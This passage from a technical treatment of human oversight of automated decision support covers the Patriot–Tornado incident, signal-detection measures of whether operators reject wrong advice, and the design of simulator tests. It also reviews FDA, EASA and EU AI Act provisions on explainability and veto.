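On 22 March 2003, a US Army battery in Kuwait fired a Patriot missile at a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew. The Patriot system had displayed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters) flying straight towards the battery. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

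That was enough time to open a classification and read the reasons for it, but the reasons would probably have strengthened the crew's belief that they faced a missile. The system identified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, a radio query that aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado had just begun its descent, which fitted the profile, and it did not reply. The system applied its criteria correctly, but they covered many types of missile from around the world, and the inquiry considered them much too broad for the known threat from Iraq.

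Telling the crew what they lacked would have been more useful. The battery could send encrypted IFF queries (Mode 4), but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted kind that all coalition aircraft used. A line reading "No reply in Mode 4; Mode 1 unavailable" would have shown that the silence was weaker evidence than it seemed. The inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, but the Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, so it might not have answered in either mode. The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through another battery. They lacked the wider picture of nearby aircraft, which would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado.

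The crew could also have checked by waiting. The inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. Waiting would also have exposed them to attack if the object had been a real missile. A fixed penalty per second of delay does not capture this kind of sudden rise in the danger of waiting.

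Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The inquiry also cited the rules for firing, the routing of aircraft and misleading instructions about flying without IFF. A better display alone might not have saved the Tornado. Most of the measures that could have helped, such as narrower criteria, the missing codes and practice with false alarms, had to be in place before the crew's minute to decide began.

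### When no useful check is possible

An operator cannot usefully check a recommendation if the shortest check takes longer than the time left. More time does not help if every display uses the same doubtful data and the operator has nothing to compare it with. In either case, a veto button makes the operator responsible for a decision they lack the means to make well. The designer needs to provide a safe default, limit what the automation may do, or do both.

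A good default is an action that remains safe whichever source is right. Doing nothing is not always safe, because A and B would keep converging, but a turn based on a false position report could also bring them too close.

The software can calculate such an action when B's ADS-B position is 7.5 miles behind its radar position. To pass 6 miles from B, A needs to turn 24.5 degrees left if the radar is right, but only 2.4 degrees left if ADS-B is right. The larger turn therefore keeps them at least 6 miles apart in either case, provided nothing else, such as a thunderstorm, blocks the way. An equal turn to the right would not work, because according to ADS-B it would still lead to a conflict. If ADS-B is right, A flies farther than necessary, but the controller does not have to decide within a few seconds which source is wrong.

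If no single action is safe under both readings, the software should not act just because the controller has not answered. It can alert the controller and show both positions, but it must do so while there is still time to resolve the conflict by hand. The design team can work out the latest moment for the alert from the time budget. Software that acts unless vetoed could reasonably be limited to cases where independent sources agree within a set tolerance and every hard limit has a margin. If radar coverage fails and ADS-B becomes the only source, the software would have to ask for approval and give the controller longer to decide.

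Removing the human check is also an option. Rieger and Manzey's participants mostly did worse with the software than it would have done alone, and hurried operators who regularly veto highly reliable automation could make it less safe. But that result concerned average performance on luggage images. It does not show that removing the check is safe when a rare failure, such as a faulty data feed, affects many recommendations at once. An organisation that removes the veto still needs someone with the time and the independent data to notice such a failure and switch the automation off. Regulators of medical software also treat time-critical decisions as a special case.

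## Testing whether operators catch wrong advice

A veto prevents harm only if operators use it on wrong advice. To find out whether they do, a design team has to give them some wrong advice in a simulator and count how much of it they reject, because ratings of trust and satisfaction don't measure this.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students choose uninhabited vehicles with the help of software that was right on 75 per cent of missions. When students saw a fuller view of the software's calculations instead of a brief one, they rated the software higher for trust and usability and made correct decisions about a second faster. But they rejected 73 per cent of its wrong recommendations with the fuller view and 72 per cent with the brief one. A team that measured only ratings and speed would have judged the fuller view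 a success without knowing whether it helped students catch errors. Higher acceptance would not have shown this either, because operators who accept more advice may also accept more wrong advice.

### Four measures

The formulas for the hit rate, *H*, and the correct rejection rate, *CR*, are:

*H* = correct recommendations accepted ÷ all correct recommendations

*CR* = wrong recommendations rejected ÷ all wrong recommendations.

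The share of wrong recommendations that the operator accepts is *F* = 1 − *CR*. In signal detection theory, this is called the false alarm rate, although no alarm is involved.

The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the operator an impression of how sound it is. Correct advice looks sounder on average, but the two kinds overlap, so the operator sets a threshold and accepts whatever looks sounder than that. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions that correct and wrong advice make. Response bias, written *c*, shows where the threshold lies:

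*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)].

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.4) is −0.25. A sensitivity of zero means the operator cannot tell right advice from wrong. A negative *c* means the operator leans towards accepting the advice.

These formulas fail for an operator who accepts everything, because z(1) is infinite. The usual remedy, which Tatasciore and colleagues used in their experiments on free choice of view, replaces a rate of 1 with (*n* − 0.5)/*n* and a rate of 0 with 0.5/*n*, where *n* is the number of recommendations of that kind. When correct advice is more common than wrong advice, this correction makes such an operator appear able to tell the two apart. With 40 correct recommendations and 10 wrong ones, someone who accepts all 50 gets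 a corrected *H* of 0.9875 and a corrected *F* of 0.95, which give a sensitivity of 0.60. A test report should therefore always give the two raw rates beside *d′* and *c*.

### A worked comparison

Suppose software recommends 100 turns, 80 correct and 20 wrong. Without a drill-down display, controllers accept 80 per cent of the correct turns and reject 60 per cent of the wrong ones. With a display that explains each turn, they accept 90 per cent of the correct turns and still reject 60 per cent of the wrong ones. The table adds a second display, which only warns of conflicting data and constraints the software does not model, and a policy of accepting every turn, which is the same as letting the automation work alone. The loss in the last column counts 1 for each correct turn rejected and 10 for each wrong turn accepted.

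| | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | *d′* | *c* | Right decisions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.10 | −0.29 | 76 | 96 |
| Explanations | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.53 | −0.51 | 84 | 88 |
| Warnings | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.52 | 0.08 | 76 | 60 |
| Accept everything | 1.00 | 0 | – | – | 80 | 200 |

Without a display, the controllers make fewer right decisions than the automation would alone. The explanations raise the number of right decisions from 76 to 84 and increase sensitivity by about 40 per cent. The controllers still accept eight of the 20 wrong turns, as before, so the whole gain comes from eight correct turns that they no longer reject.

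The explanations did improve sensitivity, meaning controllers' ability to tell right turns from wrong ones. If controllers had only become more willing to accept advice, with sensitivity fixed at 1.10, a hit rate of 0.90 would have come with a correct rejection rate of only 0.43. But controllers also lowered their threshold for accepting. Had the threshold stayed at *c* = −0.29, the same improvement in sensitivity would have given a hit rate of 0.86 and a correct rejection rate of 0.68.

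The better display depends on how serious each kind of error is. If both kinds are equally serious, the explanations are better than the warnings because they lead to 16 errors instead of 24. If accepting a wrong turn is more than three times as serious as rejecting a correct one, the warnings are better. When it is ten times as serious, the warnings reduce the loss from 88 to 60, despite leading to more errors. Accepting every turn is second best on accuracy but produces by far the largest loss at this ratio.

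Costs also determine how far operators should lean towards accepting. The threshold that minimises the expected loss is

*c* = (1/*d′*) · ln[(*p* · *L*) / ((1 − *p*) · *D*)],

where *p* is again the share of wrong advice, and *L* and *D* are the losses from accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice. With *d′* at 1.53, *p* at 0.2 and equal losses, the best value is about −0.90. Controllers using the explanations, at −0.51, would then be too reluctant to accept. With *L* ten times *D*, the best value is about 0.60 and the same controllers are far too willing. A negative *c* is therefore evidence of a problem only once someone has decided what the errors cost.

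### What the experiments found

Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their team's experiments with the vehicle task, each comparing a brief view of the software's reasoning with a fuller one. The fuller view raised the hit rate and sensitivity but not the correct rejection rate, and it made people more inclined to agree. It also sped up correct decisions, lowered workload and raised ratings of trust and usability.

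In the experiment with 131 students, among those who saw no information about the software's confidence, the fuller view raised the hit rate from 85 to 91 per cent but the correct rejection rate only from 72 to 73 per cent. Sensitivity rose from 1.79 to 2.18, and bias went from −0.23 to −0.40. The explanations in the worked example produce much the same pattern.

One interpretation is automation bias, the habit of using advice as a shortcut instead of seeking and weighing evidence. People may glance at a fuller display, think it supports the recommendation, and look no further. Tatasciore and colleagues suspect something similar, but a shift in *c* cannot prove it, because leaning towards software that is usually right can also be sensible, as the formula for the best threshold shows. Telling automation bias from a sensible policy requires a record of what people looked at.

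The meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency had a large effect on accuracy, is compatible with the pooled result. Most advice in such experiments is correct, so a higher hit rate can raise overall accuracy considerably without people catching more errors. The explanations in the worked example add eight percentage points in this way.

There is a sharper conflict with *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), which reviews 17 experiments from safety-critical fields. Six of them asked people to respond to proposals from software. In some of these six, greater transparency led people to accept correct proposals and reject wrong ones more often. Others found no difference in accuracy, and none in the review found a decline. The effect on response times was mixed.

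Differences in the baseline display may explain part of the disagreement. In one of the reviewed designs, the lowest level of transparency gave only basic information about a plan, and higher levels added the reasons and the projected outcome. Adding reasons to so little information can expose errors that operators could not see before. In the vehicle task, however, people with the brief view could already catch most errors from the map.

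The pooled analysis gives more weight to experiments with more precise results, but all its experiments come from one research team and use one task. The review covers many tasks but includes studies only up to the start of 2021, and van de Merwe and colleagues could not combine effect sizes because some studies reported few statistics. Greater transparency can also have the opposite effect. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite an experiment led by Bhaskara in which it lowered correct rejections and sensitivity.

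The evidence as a whole gives designers good reason to expect that a fuller display will make operators less likely to reject correct advice. They have to test the particular display with the particular faults to find out whether it will also help operators catch wrong advice.

### Reliability, confidence and risk

People may check software's advice less as the software improves, even with a good display. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people vehicle recommendations from software that was correct on either 65 or 90 per cent of missions. One display showed the software's final scores for each vehicle, and the other also showed how conditions such as weather had changed them.

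When people saw only final scores, they had a lower hit rate with the less reliable software. The more detailed display removed this difference, so it protected against disuse. It did not prevent misuse, because people using it rejected 76 per cent of wrong recommendations from the less reliable software but only 65 per cent from the more reliable software. That difference comes from a planned comparison, and the overall test for an interaction between display and reliability was not significant.

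People catch a smaller share of the better software's errors, but they would still accept fewer wrong recommendations from it. If every unreliable recommendation were wrong, the software with 65 per cent reliability would produce 35 wrong recommendations per hundred, and people would accept about 8.4 of them. The better software would produce ten, and people would accept 3.5. An organisation that expected operators to keep catching 76 per cent after an upgrade would underestimate the errors that get through, because it would expect operators to accept only 2.4.

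Gegoff and colleagues also defined a hit more strictly than most studies do. They counted an acceptance as a hit only if the person also judged correctly whether the software's information was accurate. Some recommendations were correct despite an error in the calculation, so people could not earn a hit by agreeing blindly. The stricter definition makes the hit rates harder to compare with those from other experiments but more informative about whether people knew why they were accepting.

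Telling people how confident the software is should in principle help them check the advice that needs checking. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested this on students. Half saw each recommendation labelled "highly confident" (90 per cent likely to be right) or "somewhat confident" (60 per cent), and the other half saw no labels.

| Label | Correct recommendations per 100 | Wrong recommendations per 100 | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate |
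|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident | 30 | 20 | 87% | 74% |
| Highly confident | 45 | 5 | 91% | 64% |

The students clearly used the labels. When the software was less confident, they took longer, accepted less correct advice and rejected more wrong advice. Their sensitivity did not differ significantly between the labels, so the labels changed how readily they agreed without helping them find the errors. Averaged over all wrong recommendations, the correct rejection rate was

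(20 × 0.74 + 5 × 0.64) ÷ 25 = 0.72,

almost the same as the 0.73 of students without labels. The fuller view did not change this pattern.

An earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, which Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft discuss, had a better result. Pilots who saw how confident the software was in its icing advice were less likely to follow it when it was wrong. But low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, so a pilot could do well by rejecting all of it, and some reported doing so. With advice that is right 60 per cent of the time, rejecting all of it would cause more errors than it prevented.

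A confidence label also cannot reflect errors the software cannot detect, such as B's lagging position, so it could make a controller more willing to accept a wrong turn.

Results on the effect of risk also conflict. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, higher stakes led people to reject more wrong advice, but Tatasciore and colleagues found no effect of risk on hits, correct rejections or sensitivity in their first experiment on free choice of view. In the earlier study, people who were worried could check the advice separately with a calculator, while in the later one they could only look more closely at the display. If this difference explains the conflict, a warning that a decision is risky will help only when the interface also provides a usable way to check the advice.

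### Professional operators

Most of these experiments used students. Of the 17 in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, only four used people with relevant expertise, and two of those four involved ordinary car drivers. In another, airline pilots acted as ground operators and reviewed software recommendations for diverting aircraft. They checked the proposed plans less when the software was more transparent, perhaps because the display had already given them the information they needed, or because they were less careful.

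Van de Merwe and colleagues summarise three experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson ran with licensed operators in a nuclear control room simulator. In the first two, the operators ran the plant with automation that controlled individual components. The more transparent displays showed the automation's activity beside the component it was controlling. Further displays gave more detail, and some conditions added spoken messages. With these displays, operators responded faster to disturbances, noticed more deviations, completed more of their goals and reported lower workload. In the second experiment, their awareness of the situation also improved when messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

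In the third experiment, an automated agent started up the whole plant from cold while operators monitored it and stepped in when it stopped. The transparent version added separate displays of the agent's past and current activities. These displays did not improve awareness, workload or goal achievement, and operators who had them detected fewer deviations and verified less information.

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators could not watch the agent and the plant at the same time, and that the separate displays drew attention away from the plant. Both the agent and the layout differed from those in the earlier experiments, so the results cannot show which difference mattered more. They support placing an explanation beside what it explains, as the grouped displays in Ham and Yoon's simulation did. Operators in the three experiments were not asked to accept or reject a stream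 of recommendations, so the experiments provide no hit or correct rejection rates.

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result from 24 US Army aviators. The aviators tracked a moving target, watched warning lights, answered radio calls and managed fuel, all at once. Software estimated their workload. When the estimate became too high, the software either took over a task without asking or suggested doing so and let the aviator decide, each in half of the runs. In half of the runs, a panel showed the estimate and the thresholds that triggered a change.

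Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and reduced awareness. They recommend hiding it during demanding flight, making it available on request and leaving the handover to the pilot. But the published averages do not consistently support their conclusion about the panel. The table combines the two kinds of handover and orients every score so that a higher number means more of what is being measured.

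| Measure | Without panel | With panel | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload questionnaire, out of 100 | 61.4 | 61.0 | No significant difference |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 | With panel |
| Watching the warning lights | 65.2 | 67.5 | With panel |
| Predicting what would happen next | 0.29 | 0.63 | With panel |
| Understanding the current situation | 0.78 | 0.70 | Without panel |

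According to the study's written conclusions, the panel worsened multitasking, monitoring and prediction, but the averages for all three favour the panel. Either the averages are mislabelled or the conclusions state the effect backwards. Until someone resolves this, the study is weak evidence for hiding information from pilots.

The finding about handovers is more consistent. Aviators scored about 0.84 for understanding the situation when they controlled the handover and 0.64 when the software took over without their approval. However, their perception of immediate details was slightly worse when they had control. The panel showed a workload estimate, not the limits on an action, and the experiment did not measure whether aviators caught wrong advice, so it cannot settle whether a pilot should see the constraints behind a recommendation.

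### Building the test

A useful test compares at least four arrangements: the automation alone, operators without advice, operators with advice on the existing display, and operators with advice on the new one. The first two show whether combining person and software is worthwhile. In the experiment with 131 students, those who saw no confidence labels had chosen the right vehicle on 84 per cent of practice missions without any software. Their hit and correct rejection rates imply that they chose correctly on about 82 per cent of missions with advice and the brief view, and about 87 per cent with advice and the fuller view. Both figures exceed the software's 75 per cent, but only the second exceeds the students' unaided score. Practice missions are not a proper control condition, so a design team should measure unaided performance alongside the other arrangements.

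The wrong advice should include three kinds of fault, because a display that exposes one may hide another.

| Fault | Example for the recommended turn | Where the operator can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | B's reported position lags by 7.5 NM | B's radar position |
| Missing constraint | The turn leads into a thunderstorm | A pilot's radio report |
| Wrong calculation | The software leaves aircraft C out of its check | C's conflict zone, which covers the proposed heading |

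Before the test, the team should confirm that each fault leaves evidence the operator can reach before the deadline. Without such evidence, a missed fault reflects the system's design and can't be used to judge the operator's care. The team should analyse each kind of fault separately, since the average could be good even if nobody caught the missing constraints.

As in the vehicle experiments, some correct recommendations should also contain harmless faults, such as an outdated position for an aircraft far from the conflict, so that operators cannot identify wrong advice just by looking for visible errors.

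The test should give operators the same deadlines and other duties as their job. A controller, for example, needs a full sector to manage, radio calls to answer and the real veto window, since more transparency did not offset the effects of time pressure in the vehicle task. The test should record a missing answer separately from a deliberate acceptance, even if the software treats both as consent. The students were told after each decision whether the advice was right, but operators in the test should not be, because controllers rarely get such prompt feedback at work.

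Participants should be trained operators who have practised until their results stop improving. In the second experiment on free choice of view, people using the fixed fuller view had no advantage in sensitivity over people using the brief view during the first block of missions, but their sensitivity was significantly higher by the third and last block. A short trial with newcomers could therefore make a useful display look ineffective. Half of the operators should start with the old display and half with the new one, so that practice doesn't favour either.

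The software should log which views each operator opened and when, including whether they opened them before deciding. Gegoff and colleagues could not tell whether people who missed errors had ignored the extra information or had looked at it without understanding it. A log would let researchers tell these two cases apart.

| | Evidence opened | Evidence not opened |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 7 | 5 |
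| Accepted | 1 | 7 |

Operators who opened the evidence nearly always used it correctly, so redesigning that view would achieve little. Seven of the eight misses occurred when the operator had not opened the evidence, which suggests moving it next to the recommendation. If most misses had occurred after operators opened the evidence, the view itself would need work. For information that is always visible, eye tracking can show whether operators looked at it, although looking at a number does not prove that someone understood it.

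The reason for a decision cannot always be found in a log. Some Delft participants, for example, accepted advice just to gain control of an aircraft. The test therefore needs a short question after each run about why the operator accepted or rejected the advice. Testers should also record what happened afterwards, including the closest distance between the aircraft, to see whether the operator corrected a wrong turn in time.

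### Why rare errors need many trials

Only wrong recommendations provide information about the correct rejection rate. If operators reject about 60 per cent of them, the number *n* needed to estimate this to within 10 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, is

*n* = 1.96² × 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 93.

Comparing two displays takes more. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 60 to 75 per cent at the usual level of significance, a team needs about

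(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 150

wrong recommendations for each display. The total amount of advice then depends on how often the software is wrong. The last column assumes one recommendation every two minutes.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Recommendations per display | Simulator time per display |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 750 | 25 hours |
| 5% | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 1% | 15,000 | 500 hours |

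The team can share this time among many operators, but these figures assume that every decision is independent. In practice, someone who misses one fault is more likely to miss the next. Suppose different operators test each display, each operator faces seven wrong recommendations, and the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.2. The number of wrong recommendations needed per display then rises by a factor of 1 + 6 × 0.2 = 2.2, to 330, which requires about 48 operators instead of 22. The team needs fewer operators if each one uses both displays, because personal habits then affect both results.

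A small test can give a reassuring result by chance. If operators catch all 20 faults in a trial, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. The more reliable software in Gegoff and colleagues' study gave each person at most 12 faulty recommendations in 120 missions, and some of those were harmless, so each person's miss rate was very uncertain even though the group average was useful.

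Adding more faults shortens the test, but operators who meet a wrong recommendation every ten minutes will start looking for errors. The measured detection rate will then probably be too high for software that fails once a month. A team can therefore run two tests. The first contains many faults and shows which display exposes them best. The second is a long session of routine work in which every recommendation is correct until a single serious fault appears near the end. It yields only one result per operator, so it cannot compare displays precisely, but it comes closest to the conditions in which operators would have to veto wrong advice.

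## Checking the design against law and certification guidance

In medicine, aviation and some other fields, the developer of a display that tests well may still have to show an authority that operators can see or question the basis of a recommendation before the display can be sold or used. The official texts on this differ in legal force. A statute binds the developer, guidance explains how an authority reads the statute or what evidence it expects, and a proposed rule binds nobody until the authority adopts it.

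### Medical software and independent review

In the United States, software that recommends a treatment can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 takes such software out of the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. Two law-firm briefings, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), set them out. In short:

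1. The software does not process medical images, or signals from diagnostic or sensing equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions on prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. The developer intends it to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation.

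A drill-down display can help software meet only the fourth criterion. A developer whose software fails any of the four can still sell it, but has to follow the rules for medical devices.

The criteria are law, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The current version, dated 6 January 2026, replaces one from 2022. The FDA did not seek public comment before revising it, which is unusual for changes of this size, according to Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* notes that FDA guidance creates no legally enforceable responsibilities but remains relevant to how companies comply with the law.

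For the fourth criterion, the law firm Frier Levitt reports that the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm. According to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, the software should also give the clinician relevant information about the particular patient, along with other known and unknown factors. In the simulated emergencies that Mastrianni and colleagues used, an unexamined abdomen would be one such unknown. A note such as "abdomen not yet examined" would belong on the screen, since a clinician is unlikely to look for it in a manual during an emergency.

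Under the FDA's old guidance, software for time-critical decisions automatically failed the third criterion, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. The 2026 revision removed most of that wording. The FDA will instead consider the urgency of the decision and how far the software automates it under the fourth criterion, when judging whether a clinician can review the basis for the software's recommendation. But at least one sentence in the new guidance still indicates that time-critical software fails the third criterion, possibly by oversight.

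Suppose a developer wants to sell a display like the one in those simulations, in which clinicians had 30 seconds to respond to a recommendation. The developer could now argue that clinicians can review the basis for the recommendation because they see each finding as it arrives, before the recommendation appears. Simulator results showing that clinicians reject wrong recommendations within the 30 seconds would support this argument. But the leftover sentence remains, so the developer would be wise to consult the FDA before relying on the exemption.

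Two terms remain vague, because no time limit defines a time-critical decision and no measure shows when a clinician relies "primarily" on a recommendation. The criterion also concerns the developer's intent, so it doesn't require proof that clinicians carry out the review. This is a weakness because software that meets the criteria is exempt from device regulation. As the vehicle experiments suggest, an explanation could help software avoid this regulation without making clinicians any better at catching its errors.

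### Aviation: detail, timing and requests

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper is not binding, but it gives organisations seeking approval for a system early notice of what EASA may expect. It includes numbered objectives for the explanations that users see during operation.

Under objective EXP-12, an explanation must let the user judge whether the decision or action is appropriate. EASA suggests that it could cover:

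- the goal of the action
- the assumptions and context behind the system's training
- the system's reasoning
- the circumstances it took into account
- any trade-off it made, such as between cost and risk
- the sources of its data

EASA illustrates the last item with two pilots who get weather information from different sources and need to know which source each is using. The recommended turn raises the same problem, because the controller has to know whether the software took B's position from radar or ADS-B.

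Objective EXP-13 requires the applicant to fit the level of detail to the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and general trust in the system. EASA expects short explanations when time is critical and allows fuller ones when the workload is low. It also notes that users who trust a system may accept less detail. Basing a default setting on trust would be risky, as with the display in Wang's study that adjusted its detail to trust. If users can customise the display, EXP-14 lets them change the level of detail. The designer can also set a default, or the system can adapt the level to the situation within limits fixed in advance.

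Objectives EXP-15 and EXP-16 require the applicant to define when an explanation becomes available, considering the urgency and the user's needs, and to let the user ask for more detail. EASA counts training as part of the explanation, because users who know how a system works can interpret its actions for themselves. During operation, users should generally receive information about short-term, tactical actions before the system takes them. For example, the crew should know that a system is about to lower the undercarriage, because this changes how the aircraft performs.

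EASA also states that in a time-critical situation the user neither needs nor would benefit from a real-time explanation. This makes sense when the system has to act at once and the user has nothing to decide, but not when a controller has 30 seconds to veto a turn that will otherwise go ahead.

An applicant could offer screen designs, timed trials and training records as evidence for these objectives. Validity is harder to show. EXP-17 requires the applicant to ensure that each explanation is valid, but EASA suggests no method for doing so, although it does suggest methods for the objectives on relevance, detail and timing. For an optimiser, a developer could offer the results of the test described earlier, which removes the named constraint and solves the problem again. EASA also sets no maximum reading time and no minimum share of wrong advice that users must catch.

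How much explanation EASA expects depends on the system's authority. At Level 1, the system assists a person who makes the decision. Dedicated guidance on explanations starts at Level 1B, where the system helps with the decision itself. Level 2 systems make decisions or act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 covers advanced automation with little or no human intervention. Software that waits for the controller's consent before turning A would probably be at Level 1, while software that acts unless vetoed would be at Level 2.

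Issue 02 covers only machine learning, so it would not apply to turn software that searches a grid by fixed rules. This may change with the proposed Issue 03, which EASA published on 3 June 2026 and which also addresses reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems (EASA, 2026). Comments on it closed on 12 August 2026. Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, counts search and optimisation methods among the "logic- and knowledge-based" approaches that need guidance in his slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

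Existing rules still apply in the meantime. Large aeroplanes must meet CS 25.1302, a certification specification that covers flight-deck usability and the management of crew errors. Air traffic control has no equivalent specification for equipment design. A provider that changes its system must assess the safety of the change, including its human elements, but EASA notes that this is not necessarily a human-factors assessment.

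EASA is also preparing rules for AI in aviation. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and it took comments until 10 March 2026. The proposal would initially limit how critical a function AI may perform, and would forbid safety-related systems from continuing to learn during operation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, quotes EASA as planning a second proposal to link the specifications to existing aviation law.

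The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. It also considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace how they reach their outputs. If only humans may make decisions, a full drill-down display would not justify a turn that takes effect because the controller did not answer.

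### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, and two of its articles are directly relevant to drill-down displays.

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer must supply instructions that cover matters including the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The article does not require this information to appear on the operator's screen, so a hospital or grid company could have it all in a manual that staff don't consult during a shift.

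Article 14 comes closer to the operator. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, with suitable interface tools. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
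- interrupt the system safely

To support a claim of compliance, a developer could provide a constraint table, a record of which limits the interface shows, and hit and correct rejection rates from a simulator. Article 14 does not specify how much wrong advice people must catch, how long they should have to catch it, or whether a screen they can open on request is enough for "effective" oversight.

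Whether and when the articles apply to a system depends on its field. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed simplifying how the rules take effect. The resulting law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

| Use of AI | How the Act treats it | Start of high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in electricity supply or road traffic | Listed high-risk use | 2 December 2027 |
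| Dispatch of emergency services; triage of emergency patients | Listed high-risk use | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical device that needs outside assessment | High-risk as a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
| Civil aviation equipment | Through aviation law | No direct start date; depends on aviation rules |
| Systems used only for military purposes | Excluded | None |

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to civil aviation. Instead, Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules must take the high-risk requirements into account. EASA's notice of November 2025 is its first step towards such rules. Once they exist, the developer of the turn software would show compliance with them to an aviation authority.

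Some decision support may fall outside the Act. The Act covers software that infers from its inputs how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The learned dispatch model described earlier would be covered. A conventional optimiser might not be, although an operator can find its advice just as hard to check. An organisation that buys both would be wise to hold them to the same standard.

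### Nuclear plants and US transport

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use its *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700), revised for the third time in 2020, to review control-room displays, alarms, controls and automation. The guidelines are not regulations, so an applicant can propose another way to meet the commission's requirements, which include a control room design that reflects current human-factors principles.

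Comparing the drill-down display with the guidelines item by item would show an applicant whether labels are readable and navigation is consistent, but not which constraints lie behind a particular recommendation. Identifying those constraints would require an analysis of the plant and the operators' tasks. NUREG-0711, a companion document on human-factors programmes, covers such analyses and the validation of the finished design, which is usually done in simulator trials with operating crews. Neither document sets a minimum rate at which operators must reject wrong advice.

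The US Federal Aviation Administration's Human Factors Design Standard, written for the agency's own ground systems, includes material on automation and decision aids. It binds a supplier mainly through the contract, so the supplier should first check which of its clauses the contract includes. A table matching each clause to a screen and a test result would be suitable evidence. The purchaser and supplier must still agree on the deadline, the kinds of faulty advice to test, and the acceptable error rate, because a general standard cannot set these for every tool.

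### A compliance check for the recommended turn

A design team can use the European texts as a checklist even before any of them legally applies to its software. Suppose the controller has 30 seconds to veto the turn. The screen shows the proposed heading and the predicted closest distance. Opening aircraft B's position report, which shows the radar and ADS-B positions together, takes three clicks and nine seconds. Under the time budget, a busy controller has only six seconds for checking, too few to reach that report.

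| Provision | Evidence from the first design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-16: further detail on request | Three clicks open the limit, B and its position report | Met |
| EXP-12: user can judge the action | The report names both sources and shows any mismatch | Met, once open |
| EXP-15: timing suits the urgency | The path takes 9 s; the busy controller has 6 s | Not met |
| EXP-17: valid explanation | Without the 6-mile limit, the software no longer proposes a turn | Met |
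| EXP-19: timely information about unsafe operating conditions | A 7.5-mile mismatch appears only in the position report | Not met |
| EXP-09: data to explain events afterwards | The log stores the advice, inputs, opened views and response | Met |
| Article 14: operator can disregard the output | A reject button works throughout the 30 seconds | Met on screen; needs a simulator test |

Both failures occur because the position mismatch is too deep in the drill-down interface. The one-second warning mark described earlier would fix both. The team can also make the software wait for consent whenever the two sources disagree.

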